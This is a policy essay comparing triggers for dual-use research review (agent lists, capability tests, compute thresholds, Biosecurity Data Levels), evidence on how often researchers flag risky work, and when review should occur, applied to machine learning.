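#### Thresholds at the leading companies

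The largest developers already use capability thresholds to decide what protections a model needs. They often revise the documents that set these thresholds, but the main ideas have been fairly stable.

- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework**, in its 2025 version, covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches the "critical" level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people.
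- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** has since 2024 included a threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also has thresholds for AI that automates AI research.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework**, in its 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" for these weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine learning research. For weapons, the question is whether a model would help people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe harm.

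OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools people had in 2021, a baseline that does not change with each release.

All three companies still depend on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", which are no more exact than the words that trouble biologists in the 2026 policy. The companies have an advantage because the same few specialists apply these words to every model and can build up a shared understanding of them. Hundreds of university committees would find this much harder.

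#### How developers measure a capability

Pannu and colleagues describe three main kinds of test. The cheapest is an automated set of questions, which might cover how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The developer runs the model on the questions and counts the correct answers. This takes only hours, but a high score may show only that the model can reproduce textbook material.

In red-teaming, experts or other models spend days or weeks trying to get harmful help out of the model. They can follow up on a promising answer, which an automated test can't do. The result depends on their skill and persistence, and if they find nothing dangerous, they may just have stopped too soon.

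The third kind is a human uplift study, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. It comes closest to measuring whether the model makes a difference, but is also the slowest and most expensive.

All three tests need a working model. Developers can train small versions first and extrapolate, which gives a fairly good estimate of how accurately a larger model will predict text. Extrapolation is much less reliable for a particular skill, which may be almost absent in the small version. A committee that uses a capability trigger therefore usually can't get a firm answer until the developer has paid for the training and has a strong reason to release the model.

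It may still be unclear whether a model has reached a capability threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached its weapons threshold, but it applied the corresponding protections because it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent two months later.

A model can also become more capable after the test. Pannu and colleagues point out that developers increasingly combine language models with biological models and automated laboratories, and that nobody had assessed how this changes the risk. For example, a biological model that only an expert can operate might pass a test on its own, then become usable by a beginner once someone connects it to a chatbot.

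There was especially little evidence on specialised biological models. Pannu and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Most studies had tested language models, and they differed in their assumptions about which threats mattered. A committee applying capability categories to a genome model would have had few established tests to choose from.

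### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is much closer to the old list of regulated agents. It applies to any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have to book computers in advance, so they can estimate the number before training begins, and auditors can later check it against hardware records.

Lawmakers have chosen several levels:

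- **10²³ operations** was the level for models trained mainly on biological sequence data under President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Above it, developers had to report to the US Department of Commerce.
- **10²⁵ operations** is the level in the European Union's AI Act. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate a less compute-intensive model.
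- **10²⁶ operations** was the 2023 order's level for all other models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act uses it too.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed both of its reporting thresholds. The EU's figure does not replace them for specialised biology, because the Act excludes models used only for scientific research, as Pannu and colleagues note.

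#### A worked example

For most large models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces into which developers divide the training data. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go toward making a prediction, and about four go toward calculating how to adjust the parameter.

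Evo 2, a genome language model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, is a useful test case. Its developers trained the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA.

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The compute used to train the largest version of Evo 2 was about 22 times the 2023 order's threshold for biological models, but less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one forty-fifth of California's. If California's rule were the only one, the model could use 40 times as much training compute and still not be covered.

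A smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 1.0 × 10²³, almost exactly the order's threshold, so the developers' duty to report might have depended on how they rounded. Any bright-line rule has this problem, but it is rarer with a list of agents, because a laboratory either has a listed species or does not.

#### Small models and cheap papers

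Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The 2023 order partly allowed for this by setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower than the general one. But some specialised models use far less compute still. EVEScape was trained with a tiny fraction of the compute used for Evo 2, yet its purpose is close to one of the capabilities that worry Pannu and colleagues most.

The threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If a new method cut the computation required to a tenth, a model as good as the largest Evo 2 would need 2.2 × 10²³ operations, which is still above the biological threshold. After a second improvement of the same size, it would need 2.2 × 10²², and the developers would no longer have to report it. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would first have to notice the improvement, and a lower threshold would also cover many harmless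 models.

The experiments in the paper describing the new method would fall far below the threshold. A university team might test its idea on a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/80,000 of the biological threshold and 1/80,000,000 of California's. If the method also works on large models, it could affect the cost of every large model that follows.

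A paper on bypassing safeguards may involve no training. Suppose the team sends prompts to a model with 70 billion parameters, and the prompts and answers add up to a million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. These operations don't count toward the thresholds, because the thresholds apply to training.

Compute thresholds can also miss fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialised data takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the biological threshold. A model that was well below the threshold would stay well below it, even if the extra data gave it a dangerous ability. California adds fine-tuning to a model's total, but this helps only if the total was already close to the limit.

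Compute thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to find the few companies that train the largest models. But if they were used to select papers for review, they would miss nearly everything that universities publish, including some of the work that most needs reviewing.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The newest proposal replaces the list of agents with a list of data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. Several of them also worked on the capability paper, which identifies the worrying abilities. The new proposal is meant to control the data that a model would need to acquire those abilities.

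| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing covered by the higher levels | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi | Viral genome sequences and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Measurements of which animals' tissues a virus can infect |
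| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and treatment | Sequences labelled with their measured effects |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural strains | Laboratory results on such enhanced variants |

The names are modeled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond, so data at BDL-3 need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

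Researchers would face no restrictions on BDL-0 data and progressively stricter ones above it. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour secure computing environments, where approved scientists bring their code to the data and only checked results can leave. A team that trains a model there on highly hazardous data should not be able to take the weights away. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing then matters more.

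#### Evidence that the data matters

Some experiments support the idea. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 did poorly on viral tasks after their developers left viral data out of training. Some of the researchers who proposed BDLs then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

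This is good evidence that viral data improves predictions about viruses, but weaker evidence for the order of the five levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone, because cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict those effects from the sequence. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences only. If future models can predict transmissibility and virulence well from sequences, BDL-1 data would be much more sensitive than its level suggests, and the scale would need revision.

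The proposal concentrates on new data before it becomes generally available, so its main practical limit is existing data, such as the viral sequences used in the retraining experiment. Nobody can recall a genome that thousands of laboratories have downloaded. The controls would work best for large new sets of measurements, which are expensive to produce and come from relatively few laboratories.

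#### A list that reviewers can check early

The main advantage of a data trigger is that review can happen before training. A team already knows what data it plans to use, so a reviewer can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. Unlike a capability test, a data trigger doesn't require a finished model, and it can catch small specialised models that fall far below any compute threshold. It would make projects like EVEscape much easier to find.

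But the levels are less exact than an agent list because their definitions cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. This brings back some of the difficulty of the DURC definition. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this and want experts to write technical documents that turn the categories into objective classifications. Given the trouble with the 2026 policy, it would be sensible to have those documents ready before the rules take effect.

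Data levels also seem unlikely to work outside biology. Only a small, recognisable part of biological data is dangerous. But a language model learns to find security flaws largely from the same public code that teaches it to write software, and it learns to deceive people from the same novels and conversations that teach it to write well. Restricting that material would make the model useless. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, deals with general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools separately, which seems the right division for choosing what triggers review too.

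### Choosing between the triggers

The ratings below are judgments about how each trigger would work in a machine learning review. The agent list is there for comparison.

| Trigger | Clarity | Cost to check | What it misses | False alarms | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent list | High | Very low | New or unlisted agents, and nearly all machine learning | Harmless work with a listed agent, unless a later test removes it | Slowly, over years |
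| Capability categories | Low until experts agree on tests | High | Skills that testers fail to find; methods with no finished model | Models that only repeat what people can easily find elsewhere | Categories slowly; test results within months |
| Compute thresholds | High | Low | Small specialised models, fine-tuning, new algorithms and attacks | Very large models with no dangerous ability | Quickly, as training becomes more efficient |
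| Biosecurity Data Levels | Moderate, and higher with good technical documents | Low to moderate | Dangers outside biology; data already in public | Vaccine research and other useful work on viruses | Moderately, as models learn more from less sensitive data |

None of them can replace the list on its own, but they are useful at different times. Before training, teams could report on a form how much computation a project will use and whether any of its data is at BDL-1 or above. Most could do this in a few minutes, as biologists could with the list of 15 agents. The few projects that exceed the computation threshold or use such data would then have to submit capability test results to the committee before release. This reserves the most demanding step for the projects most likely to need it.

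The form would still miss the low-cost training method and the paper on bypassing safeguards, because they use little computation and no sensitive data, and may come with no new model to test. For such work, the more useful part of the old biology policy is the seven effects, which describe what an experiment does instead of which organism it uses. The 2013 commenter's suggestion to rely on the effects alone suits machine learning better than biology, where a good list of agents was available.

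A machine learning version might cover papers that show how to remove the safeguards from a widely used model, help malicious software avoid detection, or greatly reduce the cost of training a powerful model. Authors could usually tell from their own abstract whether their paper is covered. The last criterion would need a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold reduction, because thousands of papers make training slightly cheaper. The committee would also need to publish worked examples of papers that do and don't meet each criterion. Biologists lost theirs in 2026 and still don't know what the new terms mean.

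## Do researchers reliably flag their own risky work?

Every trigger for review depends on someone noticing that a project meets it, and in American biology that is first the job of the principal investigator (PI). The record shows that biologists, editors and funders flag very little work, but it is much harder to tell whether this is because dangerous work is rare or because people are missing it.

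### Why review starts with the PI

When the government extended its dual-use rules to universities in 2014, Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office gave two reasons why scientists had to take part (Medical Xpress, 2014). Scientists know their own research best, and new concerns may arise as a study progresses, after the government has reviewed it. The second reason is more persuasive, because the principal investigator sees an unexpected result on the day it appears, while a funding agency reads a proposal and then perhaps an annual report.

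This arrangement is weak when a PI fails to recognize the risk in their own work. The 2014 policy's list of 15 agents reduced this problem, because a PI who wrongly believed that a plague experiment was harmless still had to refer it to the institutional review entity (IRE), which could correct the mistake.

The 2026 policy removed the list and this safeguard with it. The institution must still attest that a PI's negative answer is correct, and the funder still checks it. But the U.S. government does not require the IRE to study a project that the PI has cleared. A university that submits hundreds of proposals a year will probably rely on the PI's form for most of them.

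The PI's task has also grown. The policy tells PIs to consider risks that are "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic, etc." but does not define these terms.

### How often anyone flags anything

Rappert collected most of the known figures up to early 2014. A group of journal editors agreed in 2003 to look out for dangerous papers. The American Society for Microbiology's journals then sent three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received from 2005 to 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason.

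Funders found just as little. By the end of 2006 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had flagged three grant applications for extra scrutiny and decided that none was a concern on balance. Between 2009 and early 2014 it flagged two more, and rejected both on scientific merit rather than risk. Denmark's biosecurity centre told Rappert that it had not identified any publications as dual-use research of concern.

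Flagging a paper can lead to changes even if the publisher doesn't reject it. The American Society for Microbiology set up a committee for flagged manuscripts after the H5N1 dispute. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had never rejected a paper over safety or security, but had asked authors to make changes.

US officials reported a higher rate because they started with riskier work. In early 2012 NIH counted 785 projects that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins, and classed ten as DURC. All ten were among the 381 projects at outside institutions. NIH found none among the 404 in its own laboratories, either because the research was different or because the agency judged its own staff more leniently. In 2014 Amy Patterson of NIH told Medical Xpress that the government had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 listed agents and found a handful that needed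 special attention.

These figures show what editors, funders and officials picked out, not how often researchers volunteered warnings about their own work, so they are only indirect evidence about principal investigators.

### Referrals of pandemic research

The separate federal review of research on potential pandemic pathogens had even fewer cases. By July 2025 it had received four, all referred by NIH. HHS had reviewed three of them by January 2023, and no other agency had referred any by then, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

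GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the policy unclear about how HHS reviewed such proposals. Another problem was the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which determined whether an agency had to refer a project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO recommended that HHS write a standard for the phrase so that agencies would identify projects consistently. GAO also found that HHS had limited oversight of privately funded work of this kind.

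Critics think the reviewers missed important cases. Britschgi (2025) argued in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that HHS should have reviewed NIH-funded experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never did. If so, NIH was at least as much at fault as the scientists, because it decided which proposals to refer for review.

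Outsiders cannot easily test such claims. In its 2026 audit, GAO found that HHS does not consistently disclose how many projects involve these pathogens. Without that number, nobody outside the government can tell whether four referrals is a high or low rate.

### Rappert's explanations

Rappert considered several reasons for the low counts. The simplest is that many researchers do not know what to look for. Imperiale, a microbiologist, said at the National Academies workshop that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, until he joined the NSABB. Researchers who judge their own work also have a conflict of interest.

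Even well-informed scientists may lack the facts they need to judge their work's risks. According to Holtcamp, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid has argued that scientists generally have no security training. When an Australian team made a lethal mousepox virus, neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about who might hold smallpox.

Rappert also blames the habit of reviewing one experiment at a time. Most papers add a little to earlier work, so their defenders can argue that the dangerous part was already known. For example, the 2005 papers on the 1918 flu virus followed a long line of funded and published studies. Reviewers could have asked years earlier whether anyone should reconstruct the virus, but no single study seemed to warrant asking.

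Publicity seems to affect what people notice, too. The mousepox team said that other researchers' work before 2001, and its own later work, also showed how to make viruses more lethal. Those studies attracted little attention.

These explanations account for why so few papers are flagged, but Rappert has a different explanation for why so few are rejected. To show that a paper is too dangerous to publish, a reviewer has to estimate whether unknown people will use it, for what kind of attack, and how well countermeasures would work. Reviewers have neither the information nor an agreed method for doing this. Yet they usually take the benefits of research for granted, so comparing risks and benefits nearly always favours publication.

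Formal counts also leave out what scientists do privately. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research, such as what they studied, whom they worked with or what they published. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Some individual cases are well documented, however. In 2013 researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. They consulted federal agencies first, then got the journal's agreement.

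### Rare hazards or poor detection?

A low count has two possible causes, and simple arithmetic shows why the count alone cannot separate them. Ignoring false alarms:

flags = papers × share that are hazardous × chance of noticing a hazard

Nature Publishing Group's editors flagged 28 of 74,000 papers. The published figures don't show how many hazardous papers they missed. If they noticed every one, 0.04% of the papers were hazardous, but if they noticed only one in 20, there were 560, or about 0.8%.

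To check whether researchers reliably flag their own risky work, someone has to review work that nobody flagged. Holtcamp describes two studies by NIH investigators that came close to this. Molly Stitt-Fischer and colleagues read 3,444 annual progress summaries from 2009 and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. Megan Morgan and colleagues screened 734 projects registered with NIH's own biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They initially flagged 1.6% as possible dual-use research of concern, but on closer review decided that nobody could readily use any of the results to harm the public.

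| Who looked | What they looked at | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0.02% |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0.04% |
| NIH, 2012 | 785 projects with dangerous agents | 10 | 1.3% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 734 biosafety registrations | About 12, none confirmed | 1.6% |
| Stitt-Fischer and colleagues | 3,444 progress summaries | About 100 | 2.9% |

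The researchers who searched for dual-use potential flagged work at dozens of times the journals' rate. Much of this gap probably arises because a first screening uses a looser standard, since "dual-use potential" covers far more than real danger. The Morgan study is good evidence that most first-round flags are false alarms.

Finding no serious hazards in 734 registrations is weaker evidence that such hazards are rare. As a rule of thumb, if a reviewer checks *n* randomly chosen items and finds no problem, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is about 0.4% for 734 registrations. These projects were not a random sample of biology, but even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.4%. At that rate, about 300 of Nature's 74,000 papers would pose serious hazards, more than ten times the number that the publisher flagged.

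David Resnik and colleagues also found direct evidence that journals were poorly prepared. They surveyed 400 life-sciences journals, and 155 replied. Of those, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term.

### What life scientists say about themselves

For *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer invited 347 researchers at one leading American university to take a survey in January and February 2022. All participants worked in laboratories that manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. The team received 183 responses and kept 127 after removing people who rushed or failed a simple attention check.

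To keep the survey short, the software randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups answered the same questions, each about a different risk: laboratory accidents (35 people), deliberate misuse of biological material (37), and the release of information that others could misuse (33). The other 22 people answered separate questions about information.

The most useful comparison is between how often participants said they considered the risk in their own laboratory and how often they said a typical scientist in their field *should* consider it. The table gives the number who met or exceeded that standard.

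| Risk | Faculty | Students, postdocs and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse of material | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of harmful information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Only 17 of the 84 people in the table met the standard they set for others. The shortfall was largest for deliberate misuse, where only two of 31 met it. The students, postdocs and staff most often answered that they had never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse or the release of harmful information in their own laboratory.

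The faculty results are slightly more encouraging for a system that relies on PIs, because four of the six professors asked about information met their own standard. But six people are far too few to support a general claim. All the respondents also came from one university, and Greene and colleagues suspect that those who ignored the invitation care even less about the subject.

The survey measured how often people think about risk, but not how often they miss a dangerous project. Nearly all participants worked at the lower biosafety levels, and most said their laboratory could do little or no harm. Someone who studies harmless yeast may have good reason to think about bioterrorism only once every few years. But the participants themselves thought people in their field should consider these risks more often, which makes thinking about them so rarely harder to excuse.

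Of the participants asked about harmful information, 93% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it. But only 7% had received formal training on the subject, compared with 70% for accidents. Across all three groups, only seven people thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider risks. Participants also expected information risks to become more of a burden as a project went on, rating them 2.4 out of 5 at the design stage and 3.3 at the writing stage.

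Swiss scientists gave similar answers in an earlier project. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) reports on discussions with 46 people from more than 30 institutes. Those who worked with dangerous pathogens, and some in synthetic biology, already discussed misuse regularly. The others thought awareness in their fields was low, even among biosafety officers. Some participants said competition for grants discourages scientists from volunteering risks that no rule requires them to mention. They suggested that funders pay extra for projects that examine their own security problems.

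Flu researchers know their work can look dangerous because people have been telling them so since at least 2011. A student who improves a machine learning training method is more like the Swiss scientists outside pathogen research, who rarely had a reason to think about the risks of their work.

### Flagging from the top

A funder can search for risky projects that researchers miss. After the May 2025 executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH (2025) told grant holders to check their own projects by 30 June and also searched its portfolio internally. In July it suspended about 40 projects.

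In its *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025), Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the suspended projects. NIH had listed 12 of these in the category of making an agent resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades immunity, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

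The internal search also did not rely on expert judgment alone. Treatment Action Group cited a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe. In a letter to the White House that *Science* obtained, Memoli named another 172 awards for possible suspension. ASM (2025) and 39 other organisations objected in a letter to NIH's director that the suspensions would make it harder to develop treatments and diagnostic tests.

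People who wanted stricter rules complained that risky projects had been missed. Britschgi reported that almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the new definition. He accused the NIH staff who manage virology grants of failing to report them. Britschgi gives no independent evidence of the staff's motives, and they may have interpreted the definition more narrowly than Ebright does.

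Both complaints could be correct, because a search can flag harmless work on one organism and miss dangerous work on another, especially if different officials apply a vague definition to their own parts of the portfolio. Moving the decision from the PI to the funder changed who made the mistakes, but the funder still had to use the same definition. Grant managers also have a reason to protect projects they chose to support.

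The 2026 policy tries to fix this by adding a body outside the funding agency, the ITPRB. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes its assessments as "independent, top-down". NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that funders would no longer grade their own homework, according to 虎嗅网. But the ITPRB mainly reviews projects that a PI, an institution or a funder has already identified, and it has to use audits to find the rest.

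### What an audit can catch

Because the ITPRB may audit no more than 25% of each year's negative attestations, chosen at random, a PI who files one false attestation has at most a 25% chance of an audit. For three false attestations, if the ITPRB selects each independently, the chance that it audits at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.25)³ = 1 − 0.42 ≈ 58%

These figures are upper limits, because the policy permits audits without requiring any. If the ITPRB audited only 5% of attestations, the chance of catching a PI would fall to 5% for one false attestation and 14% for three. Auditors can also miss false attestations. If they audited the full 25% but recognised only half of the false ones they read, a PI who filed three would have a 33% chance of getting caught.

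Even a small chance of an audit may deter a PI who knows that a project qualifies from attesting otherwise, since a false attestation can cost years of federal funding. It does much less to prevent honest mistakes, because a PI who sees no danger in a project has no reason to expect an auditor to find any.

Random audits are also inefficient for finding rare cases. Suppose PIs file 10,000 negative attestations in a year and ten are wrong. The ITPRB would have to read 2,500 files to find two or three of them.

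The better reason for random audits is to measure how often PIs are wrong. Biology has had no such measure since the Fink report. If auditors found three false attestations in 2,500, they could estimate that about 12 in every 10,000 were false. The ITPRB would have to publish the result, but the policy requires it to report annually only on its recommendations to funders.

It is also unclear which attestations the ITPRB will receive. Under the policy, funders must send it all positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF research" and certain international proposals. On a narrow reading, this covers only projects that somebody has already recognised as risky. An audit of those projects would miss PIs who failed to flag risky work if nobody else noticed the mistake.

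### Impact statements in machine learning

Machine learning has its own version of the PI's attestation. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so. A year later the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

Recent versions of the checklist include a question on whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that the question does not apply because their paper poses no such risk. This answer is close to a negative attestation and has the same weakness, because it depends on the authors recognising the risk.

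Impact statements are poor evidence of how well authors detect hazards, because they show only what a team was willing to write in a paper it wanted reviewers to accept. A sentence admitting that "bad actors" might misuse a language model answers the question about impact, but it could appear in nearly any paper on the subject, including one by a team that has found a serious problem.

The biology figures give a rough idea of the work a more serious system would create. NeurIPS received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. The table applies four of the biology rates to 20,000 papers.

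| Rate taken from | Share flagged | Papers flagged out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 0.019% | About 4 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 0.038% | About 8 |
| First screening of biosafety registrations | 1.6% | 320 |
| First screening of NIH progress summaries | 2.9% | 580 |

A small committee could spend days on each of four or eight papers. If two people each spent three hours on every one of 580 papers, the work would take 3,480 hours, or about two full-time jobs for a year, and the conference has only a few months. A conference with thousands of volunteer reviewers could still manage that if enough of them understand security.

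The true number could easily fall outside this range. Most biology papers have nothing to do with pathogens, while a large share of machine learning papers involve general-purpose models that people can misuse in many ways. Authors might flag thousands of papers if the question is broad and almost none if it is narrow.

Asking every researcher specific questions would help with both problems. NIH's own scientists must answer the agency's *Dual-Use Screening Survey* (2021) whenever they register or amend a biological project. Greene and colleagues similarly recommend putting all projects through a short checklist that quickly clears most of them. They point to the "Dual-Use Quickscan", a public checklist from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office. A machine learning author could answer "Does the paper include working prompts that bypass a model's safeguards?" more reliably than "Does the paper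 pose a high risk of misuse?"

A conference could then check the answers by having security specialists review 600 papers chosen at random from those whose authors had answered no to every question. If the specialists found six that should have had a yes, the conference could estimate that authors had missed about 1%, or some 200 papers in 20,000. If they found none, the true number could still be as high as 100. After a year or two, the organisers would know which questions authors tend to get wrong and could rewrite them, though the checks would not catch every dangerous paper.

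The Swiss scientists raised the harder problem, which is that an author who answers yes may face extra questions and a delay, while a rival who answers no can publish at once. Conferences could reduce this disadvantage by promising a decision on flagged papers within a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and by keeping the author's place in the programme during review.

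## Should review come at the proposal or before publication?

Reviewers can look at a project when researchers propose it, during the work, just before the results become public, or when a journal or conference considers the paper. In American biology, most review effort goes into the proposal. Machine learning projects often have no proposal, and a paper may have been online for weeks before a conference reviewer reads it. For most of these projects, the last useful time for review is just before the first preprint or release, but a reviewer who first learns of the project at that point has little time to assess it.

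| Stage | What reviewers can see | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Aims and methods, but no results | Nearly everything, including whether the work happens |
| During the work | Early results, some of them unexpected | The remaining experiments, and who hears about the results |
| Before a preprint | The finished paper, code and model | What becomes public, and when |
| Journal or conference | The submitted paper, which may already be public | The final published version |

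Participants in the National Academies workshop on computational biology called decisions before and during the research "upstream" and decisions about sharing finished work "downstream". As a project goes on, reviewers know more about it but have less opportunity to change it.

### Why biologists want to act early

Michael Imperiale, who sat on the NSABB during the H5N1 review, considers the publication stage too late. He told the National Academies workshop that most people who review papers at that stage do not really know what the security concerns are. He would rather train researchers to recognise problems before they begin. This might also make them less likely to keep submitting a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it.

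Editors at the workshop agreed that review should start early. Valda Vinson of *Science* described journals as the last step and wanted others to assess the risks before authors submit a paper. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press wanted funders and researchers to discuss possible problems while they could still adjust the research plan.

Early review also catches problems when plans are easier to change. Before an experiment, a change of plan may take the team a few days of rewriting. Afterwards, the dangerous result exists, several people know about it, and a student may need the paper to graduate. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that researchers who make a breakthrough want people to know, so they are not neutral judges of whether to publish it.

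Sever suggested revealing sensitive work in steps, because researchers cannot take back what they have already shared. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for a biological design system, since a person either has access to it or does not.

However, funders may not be good at early review. Girish Patangay, who works for one, said that the researchers building a model can analyse its risks better than their funders. Brase expected government funders to seek advice from research institutions. Early review can also become outdated. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that information that seemed harmless on release can become dangerous because of later advances.

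### Reassessing a project during the work

A proposal cannot describe a result that nobody expects, so the United States Government's 2026 policy also requires principal investigators (PIs) to keep evaluating their work. The response depends on what has changed:

- If a project that never went to the federal review body, the ITPRB, starts to look like potential DGOF, the team should stop. The PI and the institutional review entity (IRE) then analyse the risks and benefits and inform the funder.
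- If a project that the ITPRB has already reviewed becomes riskier, the team should also stop. The PI tells the institution and the funder, and they work out whether to change the mitigation plan or ask for another review.
- If the work may have become DGOF itself, the PI must halt it at once and report it within 24 hours.

The policy gives the PI 24 hours to report but gives the funder no deadline for deciding what happens next, so a halted project could wait for months. It also penalises "failure to recognize and report" unexpected DGOF, which puts a PI who fails to notice the problem at risk.

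Halting work would be easier in machine learning than in biology, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can resume from one later. Virologists can't pause an experiment on infected ferrets in the same way. The main cost of halting is idle equipment. A team renting 2,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $96,000 for every day of waiting.

Dangerous results would be harder to notice in machine learning than in biology. A biologist who tests whether a virus spreads between animals will usually see whether it does, but a language model may learn to write attacks on software while its developers are measuring only its grammar. A duty to report within 24 hours would therefore help little unless the team had also agreed to test for particular abilities at set points in training. Punishing every failure to recognise a danger would also be unfair,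 because users sometimes discover previously unknown abilities in a model after its release.

### Projects without a proposal

In biology, the grant proposal is a convenient point for review because a laboratory usually needs the money before it can start a project. Many machine learning teams already have the resources to start. A company can assign its own staff and computers, and a doctoral student on a general fellowship can begin a new project at any time.

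A reviewer might get little warning of work like the toxic-molecule study, because the team used software it already had. Sean Ekins told the National Academies workshop that no one had assessed the risks and benefits or provided outside oversight: "I own my own company, so I am the oversight."

When a proposal does exist, the project may soon depart from it. Suppose a student is trying to make a language model's answers shorter and finds that the same change stops the model from refusing dangerous requests. The student could start studying that effect the next day and have a different paper within weeks. The grant proposal might describe the work only as "more efficient language models", which would cover both papers and dozens of others.

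Reviewers at the proposal stage would also have to guess what a model will be able to do, since no one can reliably test for particular skills until the model is trained.

### Computing requests and training runs

For some projects, review could take place when researchers request a large amount of computing time instead of at the grant proposal. University researchers usually have to apply for this time to their own institution or a national computing centre, explaining what they want to run, on how many chips and for how long. Someone already reads the application to decide whether the work merits the computing time, so a few questions about misuse would add little delay.

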